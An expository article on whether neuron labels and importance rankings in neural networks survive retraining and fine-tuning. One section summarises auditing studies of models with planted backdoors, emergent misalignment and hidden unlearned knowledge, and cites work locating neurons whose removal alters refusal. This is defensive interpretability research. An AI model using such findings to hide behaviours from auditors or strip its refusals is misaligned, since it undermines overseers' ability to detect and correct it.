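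They also tested whether the model used the information the probes found. In most cases, setting about 400 coordinates to zero in layer 2, or 200–300 in layers 7 and 12, did not affect the output. Shifting coordinates towards their average values for a different gender, number or tense changed it much more effectively. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless coordinates made the model produce the right word with the wrong gender 37% of the time, while zeroing the same 50 never did.

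The Gaussian ranking gave the best probe accuracy for small sets of neurons but generally did worst in these interventions. Probeless generally did best in the interventions, though its probe accuracy was usually lower than that of the other two. So rankings can differ because they measure different things, even if none of them is noisy.

### Ranking translation neurons by agreement between models

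In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Anthony Bau (not the David Bau of Network Dissection), Belinkov and colleagues ranked neurons by whether they recur across models. They trained 18 recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, each on 500,000 sentences. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, three per language, and the other three reproduced their English input. The team studied the 500 neurons in the top layer of the encoder, the part that takes in the input.

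One ranking, MaxCorr, scores neuron $i$ of model $m$ by its best match anywhere in the other models:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\ m' \ne m} \bigl|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\bigr|$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between activations. MinCorr instead takes a neuron's best match in each of the other models and keeps the lowest of those correlations, so a neuron scores well only if every other model has a close match. Another ranking scores a neuron by how well all the neurons of another model together predict it.

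To check the rankings, the team erased neurons from an English–Spanish model and measured the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones. With all three rankings, erasing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU by 15–20 points, and erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2–3.

Dalvi and colleagues got similar results with their own translation models, and also tried rankings that need only one model, such as ranking by variance. These rankings shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and erasing neurons in the order they gave did less damage.

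The best example of a role that stays highly ranked while its index changes is detecting whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. Bau and colleagues looked for the neuron that did this best in each of the 15 translation models. Its index was different every time (232, 208 and 47 in the three English–Spanish models). It ranked among the top 40 of 500 neurons by MaxCorr in 13 of the models, and its median rank across all 15 was 11.

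In the other two models it ranked 119th and 140th. In both, the second-best neuron was almost as good a detector as the best. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.36 and 0.38 in one model and 0.35 and 0.37 in the other. Perhaps several neurons shared the detection in those models, so none of them closely matched the single detectors in the remaining models.

Part of this agreement follows from the method. Correlation is symmetric, so if a neuron in one model has a very close counterpart in another, both get a high MaxCorr score. The erasure results are better evidence that the neurons matter, because they don't depend on correlations. The models also differed in training data and often in target language, so the recurrence is more impressive, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the seed.

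### Are neurons with a clear role more important?

A dispute from 2018 shows how much a ranking depends on what counts as damage. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units in three image classifiers and compared the effect on test loss with each unit's class selectivity. In a small digit classifier, the Spearman correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

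Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that average accuracy doesn't show what single units do. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 drops will often look large by chance, but removing random directions from a rotated layer did less damage to single classes.

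The results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that selective units mattered no more than others to overall accuracy, but a unit's selectivity did predict how much removing it lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class. The damage also built up when they removed related units together. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

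They also trained five AlexNets from different initial weights and fitted a classifier to the units of three of them. The classifier predicted which class removing a unit would harm most, based on how well the unit matched various visual concepts. On the units of the other two networks, it was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Using the unit's selectivity for each class instead, the classifier was right 38.1% of the time. The link between what a unit detects and which class its removal harms most therefore carried over to new networks, and the classifier didn't use unit indices to find it.

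Later studies looked at training as well as finished networks. Leavitt and Morcos found in 2020 that networks don't need to learn class selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective neurons matter in the first epochs.

### Recent comparisons of rankings

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to retrain a large language model from new seeds and compare complete rankings of its neurons. Several studies compare rankings within one model, and the agreement between those rankings limits how much agreement to expect after retraining.

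In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the rows of the weight matrices in five language models by importance. Each row produces one number, so a gated neuron has two rows of input weights. To test stability, they compared rankings computed from 8 texts with rankings computed from 128. To test accuracy, they set the lowest-ranked 30% of rows to zero, which should do little harm if the ranking is right. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

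| Ranking method | Spearman, 8 against 128 texts | Perplexity after removing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda (weight size × activation size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most reproducible rankings were by far the worst at finding rows the model could do without. The last two methods trace the model's output back through the network to find what contributed to it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) likewise supports combining activation size with the sensitivity of the model's prediction. *Shannon observables* (2025) covers ten training runs of very small digit classifiers. None of five standard measures, including weight norms, significantly predicted ablation damage in every layer, but the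 paper's own measure did, with Spearman correlations from 0.47 to 0.83.

Good methods can still identify different neurons. Eswar and colleagues used the two tracing methods to find rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. The methods' top-1% lists had a Jaccard index of only 3–6%, compared with 0.5% by chance, yet removing the rows on either list increased refusals. They conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient, so neither list is the only mechanism.

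A ranking may not hold from one token position to another. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) ranked MLP neurons in four models at two token positions by how well each neuron's activation separated wrong medical answers from right ones. The top-50 lists from the two positions shared roughly 0.4 to 3 neurons (Jaccard indices of 0.004 to 0.032), and the Spearman correlations were 0.03 to 0.10.

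Information about errors was easy to find at both positions. In every model, a probe using 500 random neurons did almost as well as the best probe (in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, its AUROC was 0.859 against 0.863). The top 500 neurons at the two positions also had similar overall patterns of activity, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1 on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores how individual neurons line up. Since random neurons detect errors nearly as well, this similarity may reflect the whole layer rather than the selected neurons.

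Changing the task also changes which neurons rank as important. In *RACE* (2026), the sets of top 1% MLP neurons for three kinds of task had a three-way Jaccard index of 0.085. Even with the same task and weights, repeating a search can give different neurons. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran its search for important components of a protein model with five random seeds. Of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in any search, 3,394 (36%) appeared in at least four, compared with 149 of 180 attention heads (83%).

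### Which rankings can be compared across networks

Importance rankings that identify neurons by index can't be compared between separately trained networks, because their expected Spearman correlation is zero even if both networks have the same roles in the same order of importance.

Matching neurons across networks makes it possible to compare their ranks, as with the parentheses detectors. But this covers only neurons with a counterpart, which were 1–5% of neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' GPT-2 models. These neurons are not a random sample. In *Complete or Sparse* (2026), neurons with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer counterparts in other networks. This held in all twelve comparisons among four vision models, and more weakly among three language models. A high correlation between the ranks of matched neurons would therefore be weak evidence about the ranks of unmatched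 neurons.

When several neurons share a role, it is safer to compare groups than individual neurons. A researcher can ablate all the neurons that detect years in each network and compare the damage, even if one network has two such neurons and another has six. Groups should be compared by their effects because different sets of neurons can perform the same function.

Neuron indices remain useful when two models share most of their weights. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) identified neurons that control a behaviour in a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of fixed ones. With a new adapter trained from a different seed, the neurons at the same indices still steered the model, because most of them were in the fixed part.

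## Neuron labels through further training and fine-tuning

Developers rarely retrain a finished language model from a new seed, but they often train it further. They may extend the original run, or fine-tune a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Both start from the existing weights, so neuron 945 begins with the role it already has. The exchangeability argument holds only on average over random starting weights, so it doesn't apply once those weights are fixed.

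How well the neuron keeps its role depends partly on how much its weights change. If the change to $w_{\text{in}}$ is a tenth as long as $w_{\text{in}}$, the cosine between the old and new weights is at least $\sqrt{1-0.1^2}$, or about 0.995. But training also changes the earlier layers, which changes the neuron's input vectors.

A small shift can matter for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose its values before the nonlinearity are roughly normally distributed and it fires on 1% of tokens. If further training raises every value by 0.3 standard deviations, it will fire on about 2.1%. The tokens would still rank in the same order, so a label based on the strongest activations wouldn't change, but it might not fit the additional tokens.

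### Universal neurons at three points in training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* compares five GPT-2 Small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the full run), using 5 million tokens from the Pile.

The paper uses Gurnee and colleagues' excess correlation, but it compares one reference model with each of the other four separately, whereas they averaged over the other models. A neuron can therefore count as universal if it has a close counterpart in just one other model, which may be why the shares are a little higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found.

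| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the neurons that ever become universal seem to do so in the first quarter of training, before the first checkpoint. To find out whether they stay universal, the paper computes a persistence rate for each layer $\ell$:

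$$P_{\text{persist}}(\ell) = P(\text{universal at } t_2 \mid \text{universal at } t_1,\ \text{layer} = \ell)$$

Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, compared with under 6% expected if each checkpoint's universal neurons were chosen at random. The rate was above 90% in the last two of the 12 layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. It was slightly lower from 100,000 to 300,000 steps than between neighbouring checkpoints, so there is some gradual drift.

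New neurons also join the universal group. If 80% of the neurons that were universal at 100,000 steps remained so at 200,000, about 32% of the neurons universal at 200,000 steps would not have been universal at 100,000. Even if all of them remained universal, the figure would be 15%.

Persistence in this sense doesn't directly test whether a neuron keeps its label. The paper compares a neuron with other models at the same training step, first at 100,000 steps and then at 200,000. A neuron could match a "song titles" neuron the first time and a "dates" neuron the second, and still count as persistent. A neuron whose excess correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as lost, even though its label would almost certainly still fit. A more direct test, which the paper doesn't report, would correlate each neuron's activations at one checkpoint with its own activations at the next, on the same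 texts.

Removing the universal neurons harmed the models' predictions at all three checkpoints, by far the most in the first layer. The paper also reports that removing all the non-universal neurons made little difference. If so, GPT-2 Small would hardly need about 94% of its MLP neurons, which would be surprising. But the paper elsewhere calls these neurons controls, so perhaps the team removed only a sample of them.

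### From a base model to its chat version

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested whether neurons keep their function when a base model becomes a chat model. They traced the outputs of the base version of Llama-2-7B back through the network to find neurons it needs for English, Vietnamese or Chinese. They then set the same neurons to zero in the chat version. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost on a multiple-choice test in the matching language.

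| Neurons removed | Base model | Base model, random neurons instead | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Vietnamese | 14.9 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Chinese | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

The Vietnamese neurons kept most of their effect. Removing them from the chat model lowered its score by 12 points in Vietnamese but only 2 to 3 in English and Chinese, so "needed for Vietnamese" is still a fair label for the group.

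The "English" label fit the chat model much less well. Removing the English neurons lowered the chat model's English score no more than removing random neurons had lowered the base model's, but it lowered the Vietnamese score by 7 points. Removing them also hurt Vietnamese more than English when GPT-4o graded the chat model's written answers from 1 to 10. The score fell from 8.0 to 5.9 in English and from 7.0 to 3.2 in Vietnamese. We can infer little about fine-tuning from the Chinese result, because removing the Chinese neurons had less effect than removing random neurons even in the base model.

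Le and Li describe the outcome as partial preservation. They tested groups of neurons rather than single neurons, and only in one model family. They didn't remove random neurons from the chat model for comparison, so it's hard to say how much of the small English effect is specific to the neurons they tested.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, worked in the opposite direction, from tuned models back to base models. They looked for neurons that predict when a model will give a false answer. For each answer, they measured neuron $j$'s contribution as

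$$\frac{\lVert a_j\,w_{\text{out}}^{j}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $h$ is the whole MLP block's output, and averaged it over the tokens of the answer. They then trained a classifier on these contributions, with a LASSO penalty that left fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in use.

The team applied the classifiers from six instruction-tuned models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers beat random guessing on all three sets of questions in every model, and those for the two Mistral models had AUROCs above 0.86 on general-knowledge questions. Each classifier weight is tied to one neuron index, so this couldn't have worked if tuning had scrambled the neurons' roles. Activation sizes did shift, so the team used AUROC instead of a fixed cutoff. A label that includes a threshold, such as "fires above 3 on false answers", would therefore have needed a new threshold.

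This is good evidence that the neuron indices still match, but weaker evidence for a specific label, because the test on base models used guessing as its baseline. Vankadaru and colleagues found that random neurons can detect wrong answers almost as well as selected ones.

Gao and colleagues also checked how much the neurons' weights had changed. They ranked all the neurons in each model from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least), so a random group would average about 0.5. The selected neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, but for the Gemma and Llama models they report only that the averages were above 0.58. The selected neurons were therefore among the least changed in the Mistral model, but in the others they may have changed only a little less than usual.

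Rankings are less stable. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, found that only 8–29% of the top 200 neurons for a task were the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. That is still far above chance, since two random lists of 200 from 100,000 neurons would share 0.4 neurons on average. A neuron can also drop off the list without changing its role.

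Attention heads may be more stable than neurons under fine-tuning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) ranked two groups of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter when the model agrees with a user's opinion. The base and tuned versions shared seven of the top ten early heads and nine of the top ten late ones. After tuning, the average effect of the ten strongest early heads more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116. So a component can keep its role while its effect grows substantially, and a label that describes only the role would miss this change.

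Copying neurons between versions of a model provides another kind of evidence. *NEX* (2026) takes neurons from a model's "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, and puts their input and output weights at the same indices in its "Instruct" version. Copying neurons linked to productive reasoning raised average accuracy by 7.77 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 1.99 points for the 32B model, while copying neurons linked to unproductive reasoning lowered it by 0.13 and 0.69 points. If the indices in the two versions were unrelated, each copy would have replaced a neuron that had a different role with weights written for different residual-stream coordinates, which would be very unlikely to help. The result doesn't show that each neuron has the same label in both versions, since copying the chosen neurons would have changed nothing if they did exactly the same thing in both.

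Related evidence comes from features that researchers extract with a second model. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports promising results from applying autoencoders trained on text-only Gemma models to versions that also process images. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) uses a learned map from one model's activations to another's to transfer probes, including between a base model and its tuned version. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment transferred in every direction when the map's training data included prompts from the task. A general-purpose map did worse, particularly when moving a probe for science questions into base models.

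### Looking for what fine-tuning added

If most neurons keep their roles, an auditor can compare a fine-tuned model with its base version, find the neurons that changed, and read their labels for clues about what the new training taught. Shone and Dunlap do this in Part 2 of their study, for models with three kinds of planted behaviour:

- **Backdoors**, where the model behaves differently when a trigger appears in its input.
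- **Emergent misalignment**, where training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes the model behave badly in unrelated conversations.
- **Subliminal learning**, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem to have nothing to do with it.

They conclude that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. They also use the comparison to build auditing methods that identify the trained behaviour from the weights. They report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

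Shone and Dunlap treat a neuron as a fixed vector that the model adds in certain contexts. Fine-tuning could reuse the neuron by making the model add the same vector in new contexts, such as after a backdoor trigger. An output label such as "promotes insults" would then still be right and useful to an auditor, but an input label, which describes what makes the neuron fire, would be out of date. An auditor should therefore check input and output labels separately.

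Other work on emergent misalignment also points to reuse, though of directions and attention heads instead of neurons. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment at rates up to 45.4%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were at the same locations in every separately fine-tuned model. Components in the same location can therefore take on the same role in separate training runs that start from the same weights, which is expected because the starting point is no longer random.

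Researchers who use sparse autoencoders make similar comparisons. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an approach that selects the features whose activations differ most before and after a problematic fine-tuning. This works only if a feature means roughly the same thing in both models. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) relies less on that assumption. The researchers train an autoencoder on the original model and then fine-tune the autoencoder too, so they can follow how each feature changes. Comparing neurons requires no such step, because the fine-tuned model already contains the updated version of every neuron.

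A model can also keep a function that no longer shows in its behaviour. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang (2025) similarly concludes that later training seems to mask safety mechanisms with stronger task-specific functions. In Wang's tests, removing neurons related to reasoning sharply reduced harmful responses, while removing random neurons had no effect. A change in a model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its neuron labels no longer apply.

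### How much further training labels can survive

Neuron indices can stay aligned through long further training. In ancestry tests by Zhu and colleagues, Llemma's neurons still lined up with Llama 2's after 750 billion more tokens. The evidence on labels covers much less training. It comes mainly from GPT-2 Small, where most universal neurons stayed universal over 200,000 further steps, and from ordinary instruction tuning, where some groups of neurons kept their function and others didn't.

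No published study seems to have labelled a large sample of neurons in both a base model and its chat version, then checked whether the two sets of labels differ more than they would if the same unchanged neurons were labelled twice. Nor does anyone seem to have measured how many labels remain accurate as fine-tuning gets longer, or whether fewer survive long reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, than instruction tuning. Results from models with planted behaviours can't answer these questions, because those models' training is usually short and narrow.

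The missing comparison would be fairly simple. Let $q$ be the chance that two labels for an unchanged neuron agree, and $c$ the share of neurons whose role has changed. If changed neurons never get the same label twice, the observed agreement is

$$A = (1-c)\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = 1 - \frac{A}{q}$$

Suppose repeated labels agree 60% of the time in the base model ($q = 0.6$), but labels from the base and chat models agree only 48% of the time. The estimated share of changed neurons is then 20%, even though the two models' labels disagree 52% of the time. With a random sample of 400 neurons, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points if $q$ were known exactly. Researchers would need to use the same texts for both models, because a chat model's usual inputs differ from a base model's, and changing the dataset can by itself change a label.

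## Summary statistics that survive retraining and those that do not

When someone retrains a network from a new seed, neuron 945 almost certainly gets a different role, and most neurons have no close counterpart in the new network. The two networks may still have about the same number of neurons that fire on years, and the same kinds of neurons at the same depths. These statistics describe a whole layer or network rather than a single neuron.

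Retraining changes both the order of a network's neurons and the function the network computes. A statistic that depends on the order can therefore survive retraining only by chance. Researchers have to check whether other statistics survive, because the change in function can alter them too.

### An example with four units

Suppose two layers, A and B, each have one unit that fires on fur, one that fires on water and two that fire on wheels. The units are in a different order in each layer, and every activation is either 1 or 0.

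| Picture | A1 fur | A2 wheels | A3 water | A4 wheels | B1 wheels | B2 fur | B3 wheels | B4 water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a lake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car on a road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car by a lake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

None of the four indices has the same label in both layers, but the label counts are identical. So are the similarities between pictures. Let $X$ be the table of A's activations, with one row per picture. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of rows:

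$$XX^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two cars have a similarity of 2 because they share two wheel units, and the two lake pictures have a similarity of 1 because they share the water unit. Layer B gives the same matrix, since a dot product doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

Label counts can change while the similarity matrix stays the same, and vice versa. Rotating A1 and A3 by 45 degrees replaces them with (fur + water)/√2 and (water − fur)/√2. The matrix stays the same, but the layer no longer has a clean detector for fur or for water. If the units are ReLUs, we can instead multiply A3's activation by 10 and divide its output weights by 10. The labels and the network's function stay the same, but the similarity between the two lake pictures rises from 1 to 100.

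| Change to layer A | Indices that keep their label | Label counts | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the units in B's order | 0 of 4 | Same | Same |
| Rotate units 1 and 3 | 2 of 4 | Fur and water lose their detectors | Same |
| Rescale unit 3 | 4 of 4 | Same | Different |

### Kinds of neurons at each depth

The best evidence on counts in language models comes from Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of five GPT-2 Medium models. For every neuron, they computed the cosine between its output weights and each token's row of the unembedding matrix. The skew of these cosines is negative for suppression neurons and positive for prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a few related tokens.

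From about the middle of the network, prediction neurons become increasingly common, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. The curves are nearly the same for all five seeds, even though only about 1% of the neurons in these models are universal. The paper plots percentiles of kurtosis and skew in each layer, so the comparison doesn't depend on a cutoff for what counts as a prediction neuron.

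GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them, which could have produced the pattern artificially. The team therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which use separate matrices, and found largely the same curves. An individual neuron's best match in a model trained from another seed also tends to be at a similar depth, even though the search covered every layer.

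Some of this steadiness is to be expected from the number of neurons alone. Suppose each of the 4,096 neurons in a layer has an independent 10% chance of becoming a suppression neuron. The layer's share then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{4096}} \approx 0.5\%$$

so nearly all training runs would have a share between 9% and 11%, even if no neuron in one run resembled any neuron in another. Rare roles would vary much more. If a layer has one entropy neuron on average, and the number varies in the same random way, about 37% of runs would have none.

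Steady counts are not evidence that the labels are right, and neither is agreement between repeated labels. In gated models, a sign flip reverses the skew, so researchers would also have to account for the activation's sign before counting.

### Concept detectors in retrained image networks

Bau and colleagues retrained their AlexNet for recognising places three times from new random weights. All the networks had an accuracy of about 50.0% and similar numbers of concept detectors, which covered similar numbers of distinct concepts. These counts don't show whether the networks detected the same concepts.

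Changing the training method made more difference than changing the seed. Training without dropout produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations during training, raised accuracy slightly to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors. The team suspects that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the layer's axes. Tripling the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet to 768 units produced detectors for many more distinct concepts at nearly the same accuracy. Detector counts are therefore comparable only between networks with the same architecture and training method.

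Zhou and colleagues also followed the labels of individual units through fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on objects to recognise places, 139 of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer (54%) kept their label. When they fine-tuned a network trained on places to recognise objects, 135 did. Nearly half the labels changed in each case, even though the units started with their old weights. In the first network, 109 of the 117 units that changed label had an old and a new concept with something in common, such as shape, texture or colour. For example, a detector for white dogs became a detector for waterfalls.

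### Comparing the geometry of whole layers

Researchers can also compare layers without labelling anything, by asking whether the same inputs produce similar activations in both. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced a widely used measure for this, called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same inputs, with one row per input and each neuron's average subtracted. The linear version is

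$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two layers' similarity matrices, and it equals 1 when these are proportional. Reordering the neurons, rotating them or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

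An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the most strongly correlated pair of weighted sums, one over each layer's neurons. It then repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Any invertible mixing of a layer's neurons, including a separate rescaling of each neuron, leaves the result unchanged.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this flexibility generally can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. CCA would therefore be useless for comparing our layers A and B, which have four units each and only three pictures as inputs.

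CKA doesn't have this problem, but rescaling single neurons changes it. In the example, multiplying A3's activation by 10 reduces the CKA between the old and new versions of the layer from 1 to 0.54, even though the network computes the same function. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should take scale into account because separately trained networks tend to agree on the directions in which activations vary most.

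They tested the measures on ten small image classifiers trained from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 1.4% to 15.1% with CCA and its variants. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that CKA also shows consistent relationships between layers across five ResNet-18 classifiers, with or without a correction for similarity between the inputs.

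This is a much more encouraging result than the one from matching neurons, partly because the measure gives most weight to a few large directions. In the second-to-last layer, Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks shared a space of only about 10 dimensions out of 64, and the task also has 10 categories.

CKA doesn't measure what single neurons respond to. The random rotation that reduced the number of distinct concepts detected in AlexNet by 80% would leave a CKA of exactly 1 between the original and rotated layers. Two training runs can therefore have a high CKA even if every neuron label has changed or one network has no interpretable neurons.

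### Geometry varies between seeds too

The layer-matching test is fairly easy to pass, because the corresponding layer only has to be more similar than the other layers and can still be quite different.

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured how much networks differ when only their initial weights change. They trained ten copies of each of two image classifiers, keeping even the order of the data the same. For each layer, they computed the distance between the activations for every pair of 1,000 test images, which gives 499,500 distances. They squared the correlation between two networks' lists of distances to get the share of variance the networks have in common.

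The networks were very similar in the first layer and less similar in deeper layers. The shared variance fell to 44% in one design and 71% in the other. In ten copies of AlexNet, it fell to a low of 62% in the first fully connected layer and rose to 84% in the second-to-last layer. A shared variance of 44% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, so the geometries are clearly related, but one network can't reliably substitute for another. The drop was about as large as when the team trained networks on entirely different images from the same categories.

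The networks differed mostly in the distances between images of the same category, such as two cats, and much less in the distances between categories, such as cats and trucks. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only the distances between these averages, the shared variance in the final layer of the first design rose from 44% to 88%. Averages over random groups of images were significantly less consistent, so averaging alone doesn't explain the increase. The greater consistency between categories makes sense, because the training task rewards separating them, however the images within each one are arranged.

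The networks' geometries were most consistent after the first pass through the data and diverged as accuracy rose. Training with dropout, which switched off 60% of units at random, raised their shared variance from 44% to about 65%.

These percentages depend on the distance measure. The 44% comes from a correlation-based distance, and Euclidean distance gave 74% for the same layer. The decline with depth appeared with every distance the team tried, so it is a firmer result than any single percentage.

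### Modular addition: different frequencies, related algorithms

Nobody knows the full algorithm that most networks learn, so it is hard to say whether two networks trained from different seeds learned the same one. Modular addition is an exception, because small networks learn it well and several teams have worked out how. The task is to compute $(a+b) \bmod n$, the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $n$, as when adding hours on a clock.

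For a frequency $f$, the network represents the number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos(2\pi fa/n), \sin(2\pi fa/n))$. In the simplest account, its score for a possible answer $c$ is then roughly

$$\sum_{f} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

Every term equals 1 for the right answer. With $n = 59$ and only frequency 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.99. Adding frequency 17 lowers that answer's total to 0.76, compared with 2 for the right answer, but an answer that is off by seven still scores 1.73. More frequencies rule out more wrong answers.

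McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, show that a small number of frequencies is enough. If there are $m$ random frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this takes four frequencies when $n = 59$ and six when $n = 590$. In trained networks, too, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. The number is thus fairly predictable for a given design. (One-layer networks without a learned embedding are different, and use about $n/2$ frequencies.)

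The particular frequencies a network learns vary between runs. Suppose $n$ is prime and we multiply every number by the same constant $k$. Every correct sum stays correct, since $ka + kb = k(a+b)$, so this only renames the inputs and outputs, but it turns each frequency into a different one. Random initial weights and randomly chosen training examples don't favour one naming over another, so the network is equally likely to learn any frequency. For $n = 59$ there are 29 distinct frequencies, so two independent runs that each learn five will share only $5^2/29$, or about 0.86, on average.

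If $n$ isn't prime, frequencies that share a factor with $n$ form a separate group, and networks can favour them. McCracken and colleagues found this for $n = 66$.

Retraining will therefore often produce no neuron that fits a label such as "a wave with frequency 17", though it will produce neurons that fit "a wave of some frequency". McCracken and colleagues make use of this by renaming the inputs so that each neuron's frequency becomes 1. Neurons from different networks then look much alike.

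Whether the networks also share an algorithm has been more controversial. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described a method later called the "clock", in which the network adds the angles of the two points on the circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described an alternative in which the network averages the two points. The average usually lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score for each frequency as

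$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\right)\right|\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

The pizza's score includes the first factor and the clock's does not, so a pizza network should gain little from a frequency when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on its circle.

Also in 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for a broad class of tasks that includes modular addition and combining permutations. Stander and colleagues later studied permutations and found a different mechanism, so by then networks seemed to have little in common across tasks, or even when trained on the same task.

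McCracken and colleagues argue that these are versions of one more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for instance, that a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines the sets. When $n$ is prime, the sets have no sharp boundaries, which is why they call the algorithm approximate.

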